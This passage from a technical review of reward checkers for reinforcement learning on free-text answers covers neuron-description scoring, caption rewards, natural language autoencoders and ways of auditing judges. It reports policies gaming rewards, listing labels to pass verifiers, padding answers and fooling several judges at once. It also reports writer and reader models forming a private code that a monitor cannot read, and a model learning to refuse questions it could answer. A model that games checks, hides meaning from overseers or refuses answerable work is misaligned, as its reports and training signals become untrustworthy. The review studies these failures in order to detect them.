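| Vermivora chrysoptera | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.65 | −0.61 |
| blue-winged warbler | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 | −0.80 |

After the program inserts "golden", the other two tokens are easy to predict, even if the reasoning contains the wrong bird. The wrong species therefore gets almost as much reward as the correct Latin name, and GRPO makes both answers less likely. A policy that has learned the Latin name well may give "golden" a higher probability, so the reward for a synonym depends on what the policy has already learned.

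Another gap in RLPR is that it reinforces the whole response, including the final answer, but replaces that answer before calculating the reward. A response with good reasoning therefore gets the same reward whether its final answer is right or wrong. Good reasoning with a wrong answer is probably rare, because the answer usually follows from the reasoning.

*DARL* (2026) tries to reduce dependence on one wording by encouraging alternative answers that are consistent with the reference. It scored 1.79 points higher than RLPR on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 7.03 points higher on AIME 24, a mathematics competition, with little difference on two other tests. AIME answers are whole numbers, so better treatment of paraphrases can't explain the largest gain, which may come from more varied reasoning.

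### Describing what a neuron detects

Some descriptions have no reliable reference at all. A neuron in a language model produces a number, called its activation, for every token the model reads. Researchers want to describe in words which texts make a neuron active. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to score such descriptions by what a reader can predict from them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) outlines the method:

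1. *Explain.* A language model writes a description of what the neuron responds to.
2. *Simulate.* GPT-4 sees only this description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of new text, from 0 to 10.
3. *Compare.* The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Bills and colleagues used this score to measure descriptions, but it can also serve as a reward. As a simplified example, suppose a detector responds to four photographs, which show a golden-winged, a blue-winged, a yellow and a Canada warbler, but not to six others, which show a robin, a sparrow, a duck, a bridge, a bicycle and a tree. A reader who has only the description guesses which of the ten photographs the detector responds to.

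| Description | Photographs the reader picks | Correct guesses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| warblers | the four warblers | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| members of the family Parulidae | the four warblers | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| birds | all seven birds | 7 of 10 | 0.53 |
| golden-winged warblers | one warbler | 7 of 10 | 0.41 |
| submarines | none | 6 of 10 | undefined |

Parulidae is the scientific name for the warbler family, so the first two descriptions mean the same thing here and earn the same score, though they share no words. The description "birds" loses three points for being too broad. The detector's responses determine how specific the description should be here, whereas a developer has to decide that for an ordinary photograph.

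The last row shows why accuracy alone is a poor reward. "Submarines" leads to six correct guesses because the detector doesn't respond to most of the photographs. If it responded to one photograph in a thousand, almost any wrong description would be 99.9% accurate. Correlation avoids this problem, provided the program counts an undefined correlation as 0. One version of Bills and colleagues' test also mixes five texts that strongly activate the neuron with five random ones, although this gives extra weight to strong activations.

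Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons studied in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, had a description that scored 0.8 or more. A low score doesn't always mean a bad description, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things that no short phrase can cover. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of their variation to choices in the pipeline.

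Even so, prediction can be a better standard than comparison with existing descriptions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe features, which are patterns of activity that researchers extract from many neurons at once. The reference descriptions scored only 43.3 out of 100 when a simulator used them to predict activations, and descriptions from some trained models scored higher. A checker that compared those descriptions with the references could have penalized them for being better.

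### Training on what the description triggers

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write new texts that fit a feature's description, instead of predicting which existing texts activate the feature. The description's score is the strongest activation that any of the new texts causes.

They first trained a model to imitate descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The model then wrote several descriptions of each new feature. They paired the highest-scoring description with one that scored clearly lower, and trained the model to prefer the better one. This method, direct preference optimization, learns from fixed pairs instead of scoring new rollouts after every update. They repeated the process once with descriptions from the improved model.

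The table shows two scores for one layer in each of two language models. *Triggering* measures how well new texts written from the description activate the feature. *Recognition* measures how accurately the description captures the inputs that activate the feature.

| Descriptions from | Gemma-2-9B: triggering | Recognition | Llama-3.1-8B: triggering | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia (default) | 21.0 | 62.7 | 33.9 | 49.0 |
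| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 71.3 | 55.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 77.0 | 54.5 | 63.3 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 77.3 | 58.4 | 68.0 |

Training clearly improved on the descriptions the model started from. Recognition is a fairer test than triggering, which is close to the score used in training. On recognition, SAEExplainer beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points for Gemma and 4.7 for Llama, but trailed it by 2 points in a second Gemma layer.

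### Captions that let a reader answer questions

The same idea works for photographs. In Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, the policy writes a caption, and a language model that can't see the image uses it to answer multiple-choice questions. If the caption mentions a red frisbee, the reader can correctly answer a question about the frisbee's color. "A crimson flying disc" should work just as well. The reward is the reader's average accuracy over $N$ randomly chosen questions:

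$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_k = a_k^*]$$

Here $a_k$ is the reader's answer and $a_k^*$ is the correct option. CapRL still uses exact match, but applies it to the reader's multiple-choice answer, which has only one accepted form, so the caption can use any wording.

A large vision model wrote the questions for about 75,000 images. Xing and colleagues kept a question only if a smaller vision model answered it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. The second condition removed questions that the model reading the caption might have answered correctly regardless of the caption.

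One experiment trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, using a 3-billion-parameter language model as the reader. It compared this setup with two judges that rated captions directly, then measured how well a language model could answer questions from the captions in 11 standard tests.

| Caption model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B before training | 39.9 |
| Trained with UnifiedReward as the judge | 38.4 |
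| Trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge | 42.5 |
| Trained with CapRL | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, not trained for this | 48.3 |

The first judge preferred short captions, and the policy shortened its output until it wrote only the word "description" after a colon. The second preferred long captions, so the policy added passages unrelated to the image.

The comparison favors CapRL because the test works much like its reward, with a reader from the same model family. In a more independent experiment, Xing and colleagues rewrote the captions of two existing image collections and used them to train new vision models. On the same images, the new captions raised the average score on 12 tests from 56.7 to 58.7 for one collection and from 57.1 to 59.9 for the other. The captions were therefore useful for more than answering the reader's questions.

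### Lists and long descriptions

A policy can score well without finding the right concept. In the warbler example, "golden-winged, blue-winged, yellow and Canada warblers" earns the same 10 out of 10 as "warblers", but it fails on a photograph of any other warbler. The logic test has the same flaw, which let models list labels instead of stating a rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found this behavior in reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, but not in models without such training, including GPT-4o.

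Scoring the description on inputs the policy hasn't seen makes listing much less useful. Gupta and Joshi report that in the logic task, the reward and the policy's true performance began to diverge at about step 250. A stricter checker, which required a rule to hold on logically equivalent versions of the problem, kept the gap near zero.

SAEExplainer's score creates a different incentive to make lists. One of its descriptions names the Dart programming language, a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts. The text written from it repeats nearly all of these names and produced an activation of 135.5, well above the previous maximum of 80.6. Neuronpedia's vaguer description, about web development and programming instructions, produced 0. The longer description is clearly more informative, but the score can't separate the names that matter from those that don't. Only the strongest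 activation counts, so adding another possible trigger can raise the score and is unlikely to lower it much. This incentive is similar to the one for padding under containment.

CapRL also favors long captions. The policy has no access to the reader's questions, so including more detail makes a high reward more likely. A false statement lowers the reward only if it affects the answer to one of the questions. With 20,000 images, increasing the number of questions per image from one to three raised the average on five tests only from 48.0 to 48.5. But these tests measure whether captions contain useful information, not whether everything in them is true. A length limit or a separate check for false statements would address these problems more directly than adding questions.

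### When the reader is the weak point

If the reader's vocabulary doesn't include "Parulidae", the reader might pick none of the ten photographs, and a perfect description would score no better than an unrelated one such as "submarines". Synonyms can therefore still lose reward, because of the reader's vocabulary rather than a mismatch with a reference answer. A more capable reader reduces this problem.

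Biases in the reader also add noise. CapRL's reader tended to favor certain answer positions, so Xing and colleagues shuffled the options each time. The average score on the five tests was 47.3 with one question drawn per caption and 48.4 with four, and drawing eight brought no further gain.

A more serious problem can arise when the reader learns along with the writer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a writer to describe a language model's internal state at one token, represented by a vector $h$. A reader then tries to reconstruct the vector from the description $z$ alone. The writer's basic reward is

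$$r = -\lVert h - \text{reader}(z) \rVert^2$$

so a closer reconstruction earns more. For the model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the share of variation in the vectors that the reader could reconstruct from 0.38 to 0.71.

This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be in normal English. In some early runs, the writer and reader models developed a private code, so the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on readable summaries written by Claude. They also penalized the writer for drifting from its initial style, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes as a guard against text that only the reader model can use.

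A code can also look like normal English. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the reconstruction score can't rule this out. Suppose the writer replaces "warbler" with "bridge" and "bridge" with "warbler" in every description, and the reader learns to swap them back. The reward stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions would misunderstand both words.

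Denamganaï tested for such codes by replacing the reader with one that had never trained with the writer. For a writer trained on Qwen2.5-7B, the new reader did just as well, so there was no sign of a code. For one trained on Gemma-3-12B, the original reader did better on some tests, which suggests that the pair had developed some private conventions. Using a fixed reader during training, as CapRL does, prevents the pair from developing a code together, but the writer can still learn the fixed reader's quirks.

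Descriptions in plain English can also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description might correctly say that a text is about a royal dynasty but name a king the text never mentions. To measure how much this matters, Denamganaï gave a language-model judge a true account of a conversation and several false ones that differed in one or two claims. The score runs from 0% for a judge with mismatched evidence to 100% for a perfect ranking. The judge scored 92% to 100% when it could read the conversation. When it had only the writer's description, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma.

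Denamganaï attributes this to the reward, which never requires a description to rule out a similar alternative. The ten-photograph test does, but only for the alternatives it includes. If the robin, sparrow and duck were removed, "birds" would earn as much as "warblers".

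## How can rewards be combined and audited?

Many developers combine exact match, which rarely accepts a wrong answer, with a judge, which recognizes more correct wordings. A policy can still learn to fool the judge, so developers also need ways to detect this.

### A string rule followed by a judge

The usual combination is a cascade:

1. A program compares the answer with the reference, using a string rule.
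2. If they match, the reward is 1, and the judge never sees the answer.
3. If they don't match, the judge reads the question, the reference and the answer, and its verdict sets the reward.

Suppose the rule rejects 40% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, while the judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 8% of wrong ones. The cascade rejects a correct answer only if both checkers reject it. If their errors are independent, it rejects 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of correct answers. Every wrong answer fails the rule and goes to the judge, so the cascade still accepts 8% of them.

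The opposite design pays a reward only if both checkers accept the answer. For two checkers with independent errors, the formulas are:

$$\text{Either accepts:} \quad \text{FNR} = \text{FNR}_1\,\text{FNR}_2, \qquad \text{FPR} = 1 - (1 - \text{FPR}_1)(1 - \text{FPR}_2)$$

$$\text{Both accept:} \quad \text{FNR} = 1 - (1 - \text{FNR}_1)(1 - \text{FNR}_2), \qquad \text{FPR} = \text{FPR}_1\,\text{FPR}_2$$

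The table applies them to this rule and judge, and to two judges with the same error rates. $J$ is the strength of the learning signal under random errors.

| Reward requires | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ | Share of rewards for wrong answers, if one rollout in ten is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 40% | 0% | 0.60 | 0% |
| Judge | 10% | 8% | 0.82 | 44% |
| Rule or judge (the cascade) | 4% | 8% | 0.88 | 43% |
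| Rule and judge | 46% | 0% | 0.54 | 0% |
| Either of two judges | 1% | 15% | 0.84 | 58% |
| Both of two judges | 19% | 0.6% | 0.80 | 7% |

Requiring both the rule and the judge to accept an answer doesn't help here, because the rule alone accepts no wrong answers. Requiring two judges to agree can help on hard questions. By Rad and colleagues' formula, two judges give 86% of a perfect checker's signal when one rollout in ten is correct, compared with 71% for the cascade. But this depends on the judges making different mistakes, and Zhou's policy learned to fool three judges at once.

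The first stage of a cascade has to be strict. If it only checked whether an answer contained the reference, "It was never part of Poland" would earn full reward for the reference "Poland" before the judge could reject it.

### What cascades gain in training

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often a common rule for checking mathematics answers rejects correct ones. They had a model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each and kept about 226,000 answers that were in the required format but failed the rule. Two other language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake. The rule's false-negative rate is a different figure, the share of all correct answers that it rejects. Ordinary language was the most common cause of the wrong rejections. For example, the rule rejected "odd" when the reference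 was "Any odd number of participants".

TinyV is a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to review the answers that the rule rejects. It returns only "True" or "False" and added about 6% to the time of each training step. A version that wrote out an analysis first gave similar results, but training took 54 hours instead of 19.

| Test questions | Qwen2.5-7B: rule | Rule and TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rule | Rule and TinyV |
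|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen because the rule has trouble with them | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| Average of three standard tests | 49.5 | 49.7 | 55.3 | 56.9 |
| Average of all four | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

The overall gains were 2.6 and 2.8 points, mostly from questions that are hard for the rule to grade. The standard tests may understate the benefit, because the same rule graded them. But Xu and colleagues trained on questions for which the rule had rejected correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary set. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported, which makes it hard to know how easily a policy could exploit the verifier.

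The cascade that Huang and colleagues tested gained 2.3 points over the rule alone but took 25.7% more training time. Its judge writes out its reasoning, which probably explains much of the extra time.

Their results also show that the assumption of independent errors is too optimistic. Six judges without special training recognized only 49% to 59% of the correct answers that the rule had rejected. If the judge in the example missed half of such answers, the cascade would reject 20% of all correct answers instead of 4%. Many of the answers the six judges saw required calculation to compare with the reference, so a judge might do better with synonyms.

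A cascade's overall accuracy can also hide the judge's mistakes. In Huang and colleagues' cascades, more than 98% of the accepted answers were correct, but about a third of those accepted only by the judge were wrong. The rule accounts for most of the accepted answers at first, but a policy that learns to fool the judge will produce more and more answers that only the judge accepts.

### Comparing the reward with a second judge

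One way to detect this is to have a judge from another model family grade a sample of rollouts at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. If the reward rises while the second judge's grades stay level or fall, someone should read the answers.

The share of wrong new credits that Mahmoud and colleagues measured covers only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. As a formula, it is

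$$E_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, N_{i,t}\, B_{i,t}}{\sum_i w_i\, N_{i,t}}$$

Here $N_{i,t}$ is 1 if the training judge credits rubric criterion $i$ now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, $B_{i,t}$ is 1 if every judge on the second panel rejects that credit, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. For short answers, $E_t$ is the share of newly accepted answers that the second judge rejects. Suppose the training judge accepts 520 answers, 60 of them for the first time, and the second judge rejects 30 of those 60. $E_t$ is then 50%, although the 30 rejected answers are about 6% of all accepted answers.

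The sample has to be large enough to include rare answers. In the main experiments by Lyu and colleagues, some kinds of empty answer took over a run. The rarest of these earned a reward on only about 0.75% of rollouts at the start. A random sample of 100 of those early rollouts would miss it 47% of the time, but a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include it.

A second judge can't reveal mistakes that it shares with the first. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found many such mistakes in experiments that trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Four judges from different developers graded the responses without reference answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

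These shared errors can teach a model to refuse questions it can answer. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and a strict judge rejected 11 of the answers. After training, when tested on questions it had not trained on, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. It still remembered most of them, since it gave the right capital for about 95% of the ones it had refused when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know". The problem did not show in the model's overall accuracy or refusal rate. Training with a majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss.

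Training with a judge that saw the reference answers caused no such loss, so references protect against this error. But a judge with references might still consistently reject one kind of wording, such as scientific names. Developers can look for this by comparing results separately for each type of question and answer.

The second judge should not contribute to the reward. Even using its grades to choose among many training runs favors runs that happen to exploit the judge's mistakes.

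### Searching accepted answers for the reference

A cheaper check needs no second judge:

1. Take a sample of answers that the judge accepted.
2. Clean up the text as for exact match, and search each answer for the reference or any listed synonym.
3. Calculate the share of answers that contain neither, and compare it with the share before training.

This check exposed the hacked model in *When the Judge Gets Played*, where most accepted answers lacked the reference. It wrongly flags correct answers that use other words, such as "Vermivora chrysoptera", so a sudden rise in flagged answers is more informative than a high starting level. Like containment, it misses padding and answers that name the right bird but deny that the photograph shows it.

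### Measuring error rates early and late

The checker's error rates on another model's answers may not apply to the policy's answers, and they can change as the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. To do this, people, or a grader they have checked carefully, must label a sample of accepted answers and a sample of rejected ones.

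Suppose the checker accepts half of all rollouts. People label 200 accepted answers and find 20 wrong, then label 200 rejected answers and find 30 correct. For every 100 rollouts, this gives:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| Wrong | 5 | 42.5 | 47.5 |

The false-positive rate is 5 / 47.5, or about 11%, and the false-negative rate is 7.5 / 52.5, or about 14%. $J$ is therefore about 0.75.

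The false-negative rate can fall without the checker improving, because the policy may have learned the reference's style and stopped writing the correct wordings that the checker rejects. Two measurements can't show when a problem began, and they can miss a weakness in the checker that the policy has only just found. If the graders rely on the same faulty references as the checker, they will repeat its errors.

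### Testing the checker before training

Some weaknesses are easy to find before training begins. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tests checkers in five stages:

1. Choose some questions with known answers.
2. Write varied right and wrong answers to each, sorted by the kind of change.
3. Run the checker and a stricter one on the same answers.
4. Save every pair of verdicts.
5. Calculate the error rates for each kind of change, and examine the answers that only the less strict checker accepted.

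For the warbler photograph, the test might include these answers:

| Change | Answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific name | Vermivora chrysoptera | accept |
| Missing hyphen | golden winged warbler | accept |
| Related species | blue-winged warbler | reject |
| Two guesses | golden-winged or blue-winged warbler | reject |
| Denial | not a golden-winged warbler | reject |
| No content | a punctuation mark | reject |

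Ray ran 100 mathematics answers, 60 of them wrong, through Math-Verify. It accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Those 10 all mentioned the reference value in a sentence without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends partly on the required format. A stricter checker also accepted all 40 correct answers and rejected all the wrong ones, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for Math-Verify.

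The test needs correct answers as well as wrong ones. A third program, which checks structured data, rejected all 80 wrong answers in its test, but only because it couldn't read any of them. It would have rejected correct answers in the same format too.

Ray also had simple search programs look for answers that deliberately flawed checkers would reward. With a flawed mathematics checker, the search found such an answer within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. The programs chose from a fixed set of answers, so this result is weak evidence of how quickly a language model would find a flaw.

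Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure also accounts for how often the policy writes each kind of bad answer. This helps a developer decide which weaknesses to fix first, but it describes the policy before training. In some of their later runs, one kind of bad answer became dominant and was then replaced by a second kind, whose initial exposure was too low to predict this. Prepared tests also don't cover tricks that nobody thought to include.

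### Tracking length and the number of guesses

At every checkpoint, developers can record the average answer length, the share of answers with headings or lists, and the average number of separate guesses per answer. A program can count most of these, though it may take a language model to tell two guesses from one name that contains "or". Recording accepted and rejected answers separately helps because, if accepted answers grow longer relative to rejected ones, that suggests the checker favors longer answers.

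Yue and Vance provide good evidence for tracking answer length. Graders that rewarded long answers led models to write longer answers to new questions in all eight of their runs. But when a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly learned it only for that question. A grader's preference for a style can therefore affect far more answers than an isolated mistake.

Longer answers aren't necessarily worse. With one judge, Llama's answers doubled in length, and it correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously gotten wrong. Tracking length can also miss padding. For example, Arunkumar and colleagues' policy named more irrelevant features in fewer words. Counting the guesses in an answer catches this padding but not a single confident wrong answer.

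### Remedies tested in training and on fixed answers

A remedy that works on a fixed set of answers may fail once a policy adapts to it. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defenses against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. The table includes some of these defenses and several other remedies.

| Remedy | Tested in training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
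| String rule, then a judge | yes | gains of 2 to 3 points, but one trained judge was hacked |
| Judge that works as a classifier | yes | no hacking when comparing short answers with references |
| Training a judge to reject empty answers found by a search | yes | prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found more weaknesses |
| Requiring three judges to agree | yes | the policy learned to fool all three |
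| Correcting the updates for known error rates | yes | helped with random errors, but failed on wrong references that matched the model's own mistakes |
| Using a perfect checker for some steps | yes | reduced the damage, but the policy kept using the trick |
| Training a judge on truncated solutions | no | empty answers accepted 0.1% of the time |
| Statistical methods for combining judges' votes | no | large gains in one study, small gains in another |
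| Testing a checker with varied answers | only with simple search programs | found faults that the programs could exploit |

The correction for known error rates can take little compute. Gupta and Joshi describe a version that sends about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small judge, estimates the false-negative rate from its verdicts, and uses that estimate to adjust the updates. With real checkers, this improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule alone. But it assumes that the rule is equally likely to reject any correct answer, which is rarely true of free text.

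Egashira and colleagues could use a perfect checker only because they trained on sums. Using it every 10 steps was enough to prevent learning from stalling, but they had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse. For free text, the closest equivalent would be frequent human grading, which would be expensive.

### What to report

Studies often leave out details that readers need to judge a reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the following:

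| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | its name, version and settings; how it extracts answers and how many it can read; which grader produced the test results |
| Errors | false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own answers, early and late; whether the errors are random or systematic; results of attempts to fool a judge |
| Training | a trusted measure of correctness alongside the reward; the final and best checkpoints; variation between runs; success in one attempt and in several |
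| Testing | more than one model family; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; questions newer than the model; results for each category |
| Data | whether anyone checked the references; the checker's verdicts and the code |

For rewards without reference answers, they also recommend reporting how often the reward agrees with known correct answers.

The comparison with random rewards is especially useful for Qwen models, which have improved on some mathematics tests even when the reward ignored correctness. For free text, answer length and the number of guesses would also be worth reporting, though they aren't on Gupta and Joshi's list.
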